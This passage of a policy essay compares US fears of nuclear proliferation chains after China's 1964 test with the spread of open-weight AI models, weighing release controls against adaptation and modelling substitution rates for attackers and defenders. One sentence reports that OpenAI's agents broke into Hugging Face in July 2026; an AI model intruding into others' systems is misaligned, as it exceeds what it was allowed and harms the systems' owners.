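| June 1963 | India probably would not start a programme because of a Chinese test |
| Late 1964, after the test | The chances are better than even that India will seek weapons |
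| January 1966 | Indian or Israeli weapons would lead Pakistan and Egypt to seek them |

Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, found the CIA memo and the 1958 estimate and asked why such fears had not produced a stronger policy before 1964. Miller agrees that the fears existed earlier and that the size of the change is open to question. But the two forecasts were about reactions to France, and all the followers they named were American allies. By Miller's argument, a chain of proliferation that ends with Belgium is a much weaker reason for universal control than one that ends with Egypt. The earlier fears may have had little effect because the countries officials expected to follow France were allies.

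President John F. Kennedy worried about the spread of nuclear weapons far more than Eisenhower had. In 1963 he warned that the world might soon have as many as 25 nuclear powers. He had locks fitted to American nuclear weapons in Europe so that allies could not use them without permission, created an agency for arms control, and signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones.

Yet Kennedy kept the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would control jointly. Soviet diplomats repeatedly told the Americans that this plan stood in the way of a nonproliferation treaty, because it might give West Germany a say over the use of nuclear weapons. In December 1962 Kennedy also offered Britain missiles for its nuclear force, and then made France a similar offer if it joined the Multilateral Force. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg,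 he did not think that British and French weapons would inevitably lead West Germany to build its own.

Kennedy publicly predicted 25 nuclear powers while making exceptions for friends he thought were safe. His intelligence agencies did not share this prediction. In June 1963 they counted eight countries with the technical means to build a bomb and thought that only China was trying.

### How policy changed after the test

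Some officials had changed their minds before China tested a bomb. In August 1964 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted in a draft paper that a Chinese test would push several countries towards nuclear weapons and that their rivals would follow, producing ten nuclear powers and then possibly twenty. Others were not convinced. In June, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had asked whether anybody had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons if China got them.

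After the test, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence. The committee considered options ranging from allowing the spread of nuclear weapons in selected cases to making prevention the highest priority of American foreign policy. Gilpatric argued early on against any exceptions. He thought an Indian bomb could lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian one, then an Israeli one, while a Japanese bomb could lead Germany and Italy to build theirs.

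Rusk preferred to keep deciding case by case, and suggested an American stockpile that Asian allies could draw on. John McCloy, a member of the committee, feared that dropping the Multilateral Force would drive the Germans to build their own weapons. Gilpatric asked Rusk how they could treat the cases separately when each affected so many others. Miller's theory describes almost exactly this disagreement.

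The change in Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's position is better evidence for his theory than the arms control agency's warnings, because the agency would probably have wanted a treaty whatever it expected India to do. In December 1964 McNamara supported a joint nuclear force for Asia, but in January 1965 he told the committee that the selective spread of nuclear weapons would be impossible to control and endorsed strict prevention. The historian Hal Brands considers that briefing decisive.

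The committee reported to Johnson on 21 January 1965. It unanimously recommended a much larger effort against the spread of nuclear weapons, including to friendly countries. Its members thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably cause a "chain reaction" reaching Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, after which Germany could hardly be expected to hold back. They also concluded that American pressure could work, especially with Soviet help. Their proposals included a treaty, limits on exports of sensitive technology, and a warning to West Germany that American troops would leave if it built a bomb.

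Johnson moved more slowly than the committee wanted. He had already told officials in December 1964 not to press the allies to agree to the Multilateral Force, and in June 1965 he asked the arms control agency for a programme. India kept the issue urgent, and at a National Security Council meeting in June 1966 Johnson said that if India decided to build a bomb, "others would undoubtedly follow". By the end of that year NATO was replacing the Multilateral Force with a group that let allies discuss nuclear plans without owning or controlling the weapons. The Americans and Soviets had also reached a tentative agreement by then. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in 1968.

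At first, the main change was that the United States now opposed nuclear weapons in friendly countries as well as hostile ones. Severe penalties came later, in laws Congress passed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. These laws cut off aid to countries taking certain steps towards a bomb.

#### Why the test changed the forecast

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, noticed an odd shift in the intelligence estimates. In 1963 analysts judged that India probably would not start a programme if China tested a bomb. China's test alone should not have changed that forecast, which already assumed one, yet within about 18 months analysts put the chance of an Indian programme at better than even.

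Miller suggests two reasons the forecast changed between 1963 and 1964. Analysts may have paid closer attention after the test, and they could see India beginning to debate nuclear weapons. The debate was new evidence that justified a new forecast. Closer attention is less reassuring, because it implies either that the 1963 forecast was careless or that the 1964 one reflected alarm. The records Miller describes don't show how much each reason contributed.

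### Other explanations for the change

Andrew Coe, who reviewed the book in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, developed a different theory with Jane Vaynman. They argue that the superpowers wanted to keep influence over their allies, and that France had shown the Americans how independent a nuclear-armed ally could become. If the United States had let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Both would have lost influence and neither would have gained much, so they cooperated to stop other countries from getting it.

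There is good evidence that concern about American influence mattered. Gilpatric's committee expected that influence to decline as more countries obtained weapons, and Kennedy began tightening policy in 1961, after France's first test but well before China's. But the timing of the main American concession, dropping the Multilateral Force, favours Miller's explanation. Kennedy and Johnson had still not dropped it more than four years after France's test in February 1960, and Coe and Vaynman themselves write that discussions after China's test led the United States to do so.

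The two theories are also closer than Coe and Miller's argument implies. In February 1963 the Soviet ambassador warned that if the United States spread nuclear weapons within NATO, his government would make sure friendly countries got them too. Although the cause would have been a decision in Moscow rather than a neighbour's fear, this would have been a domino effect by Miller's definition, because an American bomb for one country would have made a bomb in another more likely.

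The political scientist Dane Swango gave another explanation for the treaty in a 2009 dissertation. He argued that the superpowers wanted to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons, and that a general treaty was a polite way to do it. Soviet diplomats called Germany their "number one problem" in the negotiations, and India dominated the American discussions of 1966. But Johnson said he worried about India because others would follow, and Under Secretary of State George Ball gave him the same reason in a memo that June. A policy aimed only at West Germany and India would also not explain why the Americans pressed Israel and gave Japan stronger security promises in the same period.

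Coe also raises the possibility that before 1964 American officials may have assumed only industrial countries could build a bomb. China's success would then have exposed a gap in their policy even if no other country reacted to it, and they would have wanted a treaty covering poorer countries. This explains the treaty well, but it explains the end of the Multilateral Force only indirectly, as a concession to win Soviet agreement, whereas Gilpatric and McNamara objected to sharing weapons because they thought others would follow. Still, officials who worried that poorer countries could build a bomb and those who worried about dominoes would have supported the same treaty, and the committee made both points in its report.

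It is harder to explain why interest faded so quickly. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, ratified the treaty but showed little concern about the spread of nuclear weapons until India's test in 1974. Fuhrmann suggests that a president may need to experience such a test himself before he becomes concerned. Jayita Sarkar, the fourth reviewer, adds that the "universal" policy had many exceptions. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, and in the 1980s the United States gave Pakistan military aid despite its weapons programme because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Miller replies that the change was still large. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions and considered helping France build its bomb. Afterwards it threatened allies much more often and no longer helped those that acquired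 nuclear weapons develop their arsenals.

Sarkar also asks whether fear of nuclear dominoes was connected to the better-known fear that one country after another would fall to Communism. Miller had checked this for senior officials who discussed both nuclear policy and the Vietnam War in 1964–1965, and found a moderate tendency for those who strongly believed in one domino effect to believe in the other. Some officials may have expected a nuclear chain partly because they expected chains in general, and not because of anything they had learned about India or Japan.

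In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) argues that fears of domino effects are necessary to explain why American policy became both stricter and universal. The records support a weaker claim. Domino fears probably determined when the United States gave up selective sharing, and they were the main argument used by opponents of sharing. It is hard to show that these fears were necessary, because the same officials also worried about influence, Germany and nuclear war. Coe, who disagrees with Miller on much of this, accepts that domino fears were a constant concern in the cases the book covers.

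### Were the domino effects large?

Officials may have acted on the fear of a chain even if it was exaggerated. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, points out that only five more countries built nuclear weapons in the 40 years after China's test: India, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is one every eight years, compared with about one every five years between the first American bomb and China's. South Africa later gave its weapons up. Israel's bomb did not set off a regional chain, even though rivals surrounded the country. The group also warns that talk of inevitable dominoes gives other countries an excuse to seek the bomb, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling.

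Coe reaches a similar conclusion from Miller's own evidence. If the United States could stop most other countries from getting the bomb even after six countries besides itself had it, the pressure to follow cannot have been overwhelming, and the United States could perhaps have made a few exceptions safely.

Miller says in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a nuclear arsenal after China's test, and that American efforts were important in stopping all but India. On this view, as many as four countries might have followed China in getting nuclear weapons without American pressure, instead of one.

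Historians can't tell which of these views is right from the number of countries that followed China. Suppose each of the four countries had a 50% chance of building a bomb without American pressure, and that pressure stopped two out of three of those that would otherwise have built one. The expected number of new arsenals is 4 × 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.67. If each country instead had a one-in-six chance and American pressure did nothing, the expected number is the same, 4 × 1/6. Historians need to know whether China's test made each country more interested in the bomb, and why the country then stopped.

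#### India

India is the best evidence for a domino effect. It had a hostile nuclear neighbour, a public debate began soon after China's test, and it later built an arsenal. If Sarkar is right that Washington did nothing about India's ambitions in 1966, the only one of the four countries to go ahead had faced relatively little direct pressure, so pressure may have helped restrain the others. But India probably also had a stronger motive than Japan or Australia, and either factor could explain the difference in outcome. Nearly ten years passed between China's test and India's, so there could be other causes too. Records showing that India's leaders approved weapons work because of China, and that they expected few penalties, would support Miller on both points.

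#### Taiwan

Taiwan is the best evidence that American pressure could end a weapons programme. The United States intervened to stop the programme there, and Miller counts Taiwan among the few countries that sanctions turned back after a programme had begun. Taiwan is weaker evidence that China's bomb started the programme, because China was a threat with or without the bomb, and Macdonald notes that Taiwan may also have feared that the Americans would abandon it. A clear increase in weapons work soon after China's first nuclear test in October 1964 would favour the domino explanation, while an increase that followed signs of American withdrawal would count against it.

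#### Japan and Australia

American analysts wrote in 1963 that Japan would feel more pressure after a Chinese test but would be more reluctant than most countries to build a bomb. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation using declassified American records, finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went "down the nuclear weapons path to some degree" despite having American security guarantees, which could mean anything from a feasibility study to a weapons programme. Japan's case would support Miller if its leaders dropped the idea only after the Americans strengthened their promises in 1965–1966. American pressure would have made little difference if they had already rejected it for their own reasons. Australia raises the same question, which cabinet papers from before and after China's test might answer.

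Macdonald criticised the book for having less evidence about the thinking of the governments under pressure than about American thinking. Miller agreed. Many foreign records are still secret or in languages he could not use, so he often had to judge from countries' actions whether threats had worked.

#### What sanctions and exports add

According to Fuhrmann's review, sanctions ended only 3 of the 22 weapons programmes they targeted, or about 14%. Miller explains that this count understates their effect because it leaves out countries that never started a programme for fear of sanctions. Those that go ahead anyway are the least likely to give in. He adds that no country firmly aligned with the United States has begun a weapons programme since the late 1970s, when the threat of sanctions became credible. This is fairly good evidence that American pressure can work, but it comes from too late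 a period to explain why Japan and Australia held back in the 1960s.

The years before credible sanctions are also useful because control was still weak. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, which a critic who looks only at finished arsenals would miss. But China's test is an unlikely reason for Libya or South Africa to want a bomb. Before 1980, European companies and governments were exporting technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to countries including Pakistan, Iraq, Brazil and Taiwan. Easier access to technology could have led several countries to start at about the same time, which would be parallel development.

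Miller seems to be right that the critics underestimate domino effects by counting only arsenals. But the committee was probably too pessimistic about them. It warned that the number of countries with weapons programmes might start growing faster within months, and nothing that dramatic happened, even though the United States could not credibly threaten sanctions for another decade.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

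After China's test, any other country that wanted a bomb still had to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large, conspicuous facilities. In 1957 the CIA expected Sweden to wait until about 1961 because its reactors would not have made enough plutonium before then. Controls on exports and materials could therefore slow a country even after it had decided to build a weapon.

An open-weight release passes on the capability itself, whereas China's test, like OpenAI's announcement of GPT-3, left rivals to build their own. Kimi K3's weights would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive, and anyone who has them can make more copies. Users still need chips to run the model, which makes chips the nearest equivalent of plutonium, but chips have many legitimate uses and can be rented by the hour. The nuclear equivalent of releasing K3 would be handing out finished weapons that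 anyone could duplicate, which no government has ever done.

The United States also had unusual influence over the countries it worried about. Of perhaps a dozen, many relied on American troops, aid or trade, so a threat to withdraw these could change a government's mind. A person who has downloaded an AI model may be anonymous and usually has nothing from Washington to lose. Rival AI developers are more like those countries, since they are few and need expensive hardware, but they can follow one another within months. India, the first country to follow China, tested a nuclear device ten years after China did, and American officials still had time to write new laws in response.

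## Whether expecting a chain justifies stronger or weaker control

After China's 1964 nuclear test, most American officials who expected one nuclear weapons programme to lead to others wanted stricter control. Among people who expect an AI capability to spread, some want governments to stop its release, while others conclude that stopping it would be pointless. Who is right depends on why the capability will spread and whether anyone can prevent it.

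A complete argument for stopping a release needs five premises:

1. The release will cause other developers to acquire the capability.
2. The added holders will do serious harm.
3. A government can stop the first release.
4. No adequate substitute will arrive soon.
5. Stopping the release will cost less than the harm it avoids.

The chain belief is only the claim that the release will cause others. Someone can be sure of that and still oppose control because they reject one of the other premises in the argument for it.

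### The argument for stopping a release

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually clear case for control. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. They want companies to protect unreleased model weights from theft and put safeguards in models the public can use. They also propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

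Their main concern here is terrorists and small hostile states. They think publishing such weights may be far worse than letting a rival superpower steal them, because everyone would get the model and nobody could take it back. This argument holds even without a chain, because direct access alone could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

#### The release will cause others

Developers who follow a release with similar models may already have been working on them. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tries to rule this out. It notes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025, and argues that repeated distillation explains this better than independent innovation. But parallel development can also produce a steady lag.

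An argument for a chain is more convincing if it explains how one model helps the next. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, and that this will matter more as AI speeds up AI research. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accused of distillation, already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If CNAS is right, the chain often starts with a closed model on sale to the public, which would still be available to distil if a government blocked only open-weight releases.

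#### The added holders will do serious harm

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker who uses an AI model still has to obtain materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how to carry out a biological attack. Governments can intervene at those steps, for example by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. In cybersecurity, automated tools have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale that people cannot match. Anyone can download these tools, yet they have mainly helped defenders, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

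Open-weight models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Defenders who depend on closed models can be blocked in this way, although a closed developer could avoid the problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted version.

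Biology may be different. In a post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei worries that a capable model could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also doubt that defensive technology will keep up with biological weapons. CBS News reports that Anthropic found uses of Claude, a closed model, that could support biological weapons development, and banned accounts involved in misuse. It could not have done either if the users had been running a downloaded model.

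How much harm a further release does depends on what it adds to the models already available. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, a terrorist can download them, so a second open model of the same quality changes little. A second model matters more if it is more capable or much easier to run. A chain is also more worrying if it begins with a closed model and ends with an open one.

#### A government can stop the first release

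A government has the most power over developers in its own country, and many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. The United States could ban its own companies from using Chinese models, but Amodei argues that this would do nothing about misuse, since bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

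Stopping an American developer could be difficult too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption software as a discouraging precedent. The American government once restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions.

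Control is more practical before a model exists. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence naming the recipient for each sale of high-end chips. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays and switch itself off if moved to a forbidden country. Such measures could keep some developers from training a dangerous model, but they would not help much once its weights were on thousands of hard drives.

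Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect American companies to keep their weights secret from a superpower. Trying could mean removing the Chinese nationals who, they say, make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They therefore assume only that a government can keep dangerous weights from the general public, even if it can't keep them from the Chinese government.

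#### No substitute will arrive soon

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and preventing people from getting a particular capability. Controlling the most advanced models is easier, because they keep getting more expensive to train and only a few organisations can afford them. But any particular capability soon gets cheaper. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or by half about every six months.

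Toner asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less uranium each year. At first governments could watch large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective.

One developer's restraint can also fail because another publishes something similar. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that by July an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 outperformed it on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may not have been a substitute for Claude Opus 4 in helping with weapons. Forecasts of substitutes therefore have to be about a specific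 dangerous capability rather than models in general.

Even if a substitute will arrive within months, those months may be useful. A Washington Post article carried by The Nightly says the American lead in cyber capability gives government and business time to strengthen their defences before sophisticated attacks become widespread. Toner supports short delays for much the same reason.

#### Stopping the release costs less than the harm it avoids

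Kapoor and Narayanan worry that controls will escalate. If open models are only months behind, a government determined to stop a capability from spreading has to restrict open weights, then access to capable closed models, and may end up deciding which models and research anyone can publish. They ask supporters of control to say where they would stop. They also point out that encryption, which the government once treated as a danger, became the basis of online banking and shopping. Nobody could have included those benefits in an estimate of the harm from restricting it.

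A narrow rule would give up fewer of the benefits of open models. Hendrycks and colleagues' ban would cover only open models with expert-level virology skills. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose releasing models in tiers, based on how safe developers can show them to be. Most models could remain fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data. Other researchers could experiment with models in a sandbox without getting the weights.

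Tiers would preserve some benefits of openness, but each has weaknesses. A verified researcher can leak a downloaded model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023. A sandbox avoids this but gives researchers less freedom to modify the model. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

A narrow rule may not stay narrow, either. If the ban applies to a fixed capability and training costs fall as quickly as Kembery's source projects, it might cover three companies today and hundreds of university groups in five years. The government would then have to inspect far more people to enforce the same rule.

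### The argument for preparing instead

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the spread of AI blocks good uses along with bad ones and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They want governments to put more effort into adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of spread.

Adaptation works whatever caused the spread. A patched hospital network is safer against an attacker using a leaked model, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all. Controls on release are more brittle. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if a country relies on them and somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail at once, leaving the country with no other defence. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also favours hardening systems, expects this approach to look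 more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation.

Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure prepare for AI-driven attacks, expanding disease monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas only as a sketch. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest paying people who report software flaws and providing AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small businesses that can't afford it.

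A government that gives up on control because it plans to adapt has to follow through on that plan. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to adapt, and blame a federal government that is bad at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies. If that doesn't change, a government that rejects control in favour of resilience may end up with neither.

Saying that a capability is coming anyway also leaves out when it will come. If a hospital needs nine months to replace vulnerable software, a nine-month delay could protect its patients even though attackers will eventually get the model. Toner calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what a new model will let bad actors do, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier or by delaying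 wide access.

Toner therefore objects to trying to keep a capability from ever spreading, not to all control. She says that many supporters of nonproliferation, when she presses them, only want to delay open releases by a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Supporters and critics of nonproliferation thus disagree less about short delays than those labels suggest.

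The buffer could still be too short. Toner doubts that society would cope if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to human misuse, and is much less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that were out of control.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Anthropic and other American companies argued publicly about what the government should do. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, had signed an open letter defending open-weight models when it came out on 24 July. The letter had 77 signatories by 27 July, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Axios called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

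The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which now supports much of the internet. They argue that open weights let businesses build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and keep customers from depending on one provider. In their view, openness also makes AI safer, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models, and because more people can find and fix a model's flaws if they can examine it. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

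These are mostly arguments that more holders would be good, and they apply equally if one release leads to many others. If each new holder does more good than harm, a long chain is a reason to encourage the first release. The signatories want some chains, since they hope open weights will create more rivalry among developers. Many of them would also profit from this, because they sell chips, rent out computing or build products on open models.

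Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they help competition and give customers more control. But he disputed the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted pre-release testing to settle such questions. The signatories' evidence from ordinary software doesn't show that he is wrong about biology, though he had no test results showing that he was right.

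He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this because the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the Chinese military. He would therefore keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation. The mandatory testing he proposes would address cyberattacks, biological attacks and badly behaved models.

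The testing would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. It would depend on China taking part, and Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it would benefit too. The White House was planning a much weaker review of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the review would be voluntary and would exempt lower-cost open models.

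### Chains, parallel development and what a government can stop

The arguments for control and for preparation rest on different beliefs about how a capability spreads. If one release causes others, stopping it also stops those that depend on it, but if developers are advancing in parallel, stopping one hardly affects the rest. A government might still slow them all by restricting something they need, such as chips, but that is a much larger intervention than blocking one model.

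| | A government can stop the source | A government can't stop the source |
|---|---|---|
| One release causes others | Block, delay or restrict the first release, or stop rivals from distilling it: Hendrycks and colleagues on virology models; Özcan and colleagues on restricted tiers; Amodei on distillation | Prepare for the release and try to influence what others build on: Manhattan Institute on American alternatives to Chinese models |
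| Developers advance in parallel | Restrict shared inputs, with as many countries as possible: Barnett and Scher on a worldwide halt; Hendrycks and colleagues on tracking chips; Amodei on chip exports | Invest in defence and adaptation: Kapoor and Narayanan; Toner, who would also use short delays |

Amodei and Hendrycks and colleagues each appear twice because they propose different measures for different problems. Banning the publication of a dangerous model prevents others from using or building on it. Chip tracking can slow a developer that has never seen the model.

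Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest. They want countries to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, partly by controlling specialised chips, and eventually to carry out the halt. In principle, a halt would stop parallel development as well as chains. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement and would delay the benefits of AI, but they accept these drawbacks because they think AI could cause human extinction, a much larger harm than most supporters of tiers or delays have in mind.

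The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, worries mainly about Chinese models that the United States can't withdraw. Developers have made 151,448 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as from Meta's models. The institute wants leading American laboratories to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have judged the risks acceptable. In return, the laboratories would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The releases could change which country's models people build on, but they would also add to the supply of open models. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish.

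The signatories of the July letter are harder to classify because they mainly argue that more holders would be good. They come closest to believing that the United States can't stop the spread, since they warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

A government will often be unsure whether one release will set off others. If it delays a release because it wrongly expects a chain, rivals will produce similar models anyway and the public will have lost some months of use. If it allows the release because it wrongly expects parallel development, it can't recover the weights. This difference favours a short delay when the possible harm is severe and the government can use the time to learn more. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, because the public's loss would continue for as long as the ban did.

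### Longer chains and faster substitutes

A government that becomes more convinced of a chain may still have less reason to stop a release, because substitutes may also be arriving faster. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each holder of a capability does the same expected harm each month, and that stopping a release prevents this harm only until a substitute arrives. Using the earlier formula for the expected number of holders, the value of stopping the release is proportional to

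1/(1 − R) × months until a substitute arrives.

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the expected number of holders from 2 to 5, which multiplies the value of stopping the release by 2.5. Cutting the wait for a substitute from 24 months to 4 divides that value by 6. If both change, the value falls from 48 holder-months to 20. R would have to rise to about 0.92, for an average of 12 holders, to offset the shorter wait.

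The formula also assumes that all the holders appear at once, but each developer needs time to learn from the previous one. The last column of the table assumes that each link takes three months.

| R | Wait for a substitute | Holder-months prevented, if all holders appear at once | Holder-months prevented, if each link takes three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 | 42 |
| 0.8 | 24 months | 120 | 70 |
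| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 20 | 4.8 |

With a four-month wait, there is time for only one link. The original holder has the capability for four months, and an average of 0.8 followers have it for one month each, for a total of 4.8 holder-months. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.8 makes little difference, because most of the longer chain would have formed after the substitute arrived. With a 24-month wait, the same increase in R multiplies the value by about 1.7.

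A government considering whether to block a release because it might set off a chain should therefore first find out how soon a substitute will arrive. If a substitute is only a few months away, evidence that R is high should make little difference to the decision, and the main reason to block the release would be the harm from direct access during those months.

A short delay can still help more than this arithmetic implies, because the harm may vary from month to month. If defenders need three months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, a four-month delay would give them time to finish, and extending it by 20 months would add much less protection. If the fixes take a year, a four-month delay may achieve little unless defenders know what to fix and start at once.

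## Whom withholding a model delays

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. A well-funded hacking group might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, while a hospital's security staff often can't do any of these. Withholding the model would then delay the hospital longer than the hackers. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when this happens and how much it should matter in deciding whether to release a model.

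### The search for a substitute

Commey starts with a laboratory that has an AI system useful to both attackers and defenders. If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries find an adequate substitute at a rate of λS per year, and defenders find one at a rate of λD. The average wait is 1/λ, so a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. Each rate is the sum of the rates for every route to a substitute. For example, if adversaries would steal the weights at a rate of 0.3 and get a rival's model at a rate of 0.65, λS is 0.95.

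Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of having found one by date t is 1 − exp(−λt). Commey's illustrative baseline uses yearly rates of λS = 0.95 for adversaries and λD = 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, the chance of having a substitute is 61% for adversaries and 50% for defenders.

To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is

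λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A group's discounted years of access rise with its λ, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λS, the adversaries' value, is greater than λD, the defenders'. At the baseline, with a discount rate of ρ = 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the laboratory released the model immediately, so restriction delays both groups, but defenders slightly more.

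A second formula gives the effect of release by a particular date. Suppose the capability is worth q to a group. Release gives it to the group for certain, but the group might have found a substitute by then anyway. Release therefore adds only

q × exp(−λt)

of expected capability. This is the counterfactual effect of the release, worked out separately for each group. The table shows it after one year for the baseline rates and for two of Commey's other examples.

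| Case | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| λS = 0.95, λD = 0.70, equally useful to both (q = 1) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| λS = 0.2, λD = 1.5, equally useful to both (q = 1) | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| λS = 2, λD = 0.5, five times as useful to adversaries (q = 5 and 1) | 0.68 | 0.61 |

When the model is equally useful to both groups, the group that is slower to find a substitute gains more from its release. In the last row, defenders are slower, but adversaries still gain more because the model is so much more useful to them.

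### Why this does not settle whether to release

Neither formula includes opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not look for a substitute. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them almost the full q. With the rates in the first row, release adds 0.50 to defenders, 0.39 to sophisticated adversaries and about 1 to opportunists. Suppose each unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. Release then has a net benefit of 0.11 before counting the opportunists. It does more harm than good if the opportunists together cause more than about 11% as much harm per unit as the sophisticated adversaries do.

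Releasing a model can strengthen defence by letting more people use it to protect more systems. Thousands of software maintainers know programs and local systems that a few large companies would never examine, but they add protection only if they use the model. The argument for restriction is that nobody can recall published weights.

In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for release. Release may become better than control once λS, the rate of substitution by sophisticated adversaries, passes some threshold. But there may be no such threshold, because severe opportunistic misuse can make control better however fast substitution is, and large benefits can make release better even if substitution is slow.

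In the extreme case, a hostile government already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model then does not reduce that government's capability, though it may still stop opportunists. A long enough chain of releases would eventually give every sophisticated adversary an adequate substitute.

### The chance that defenders finish first

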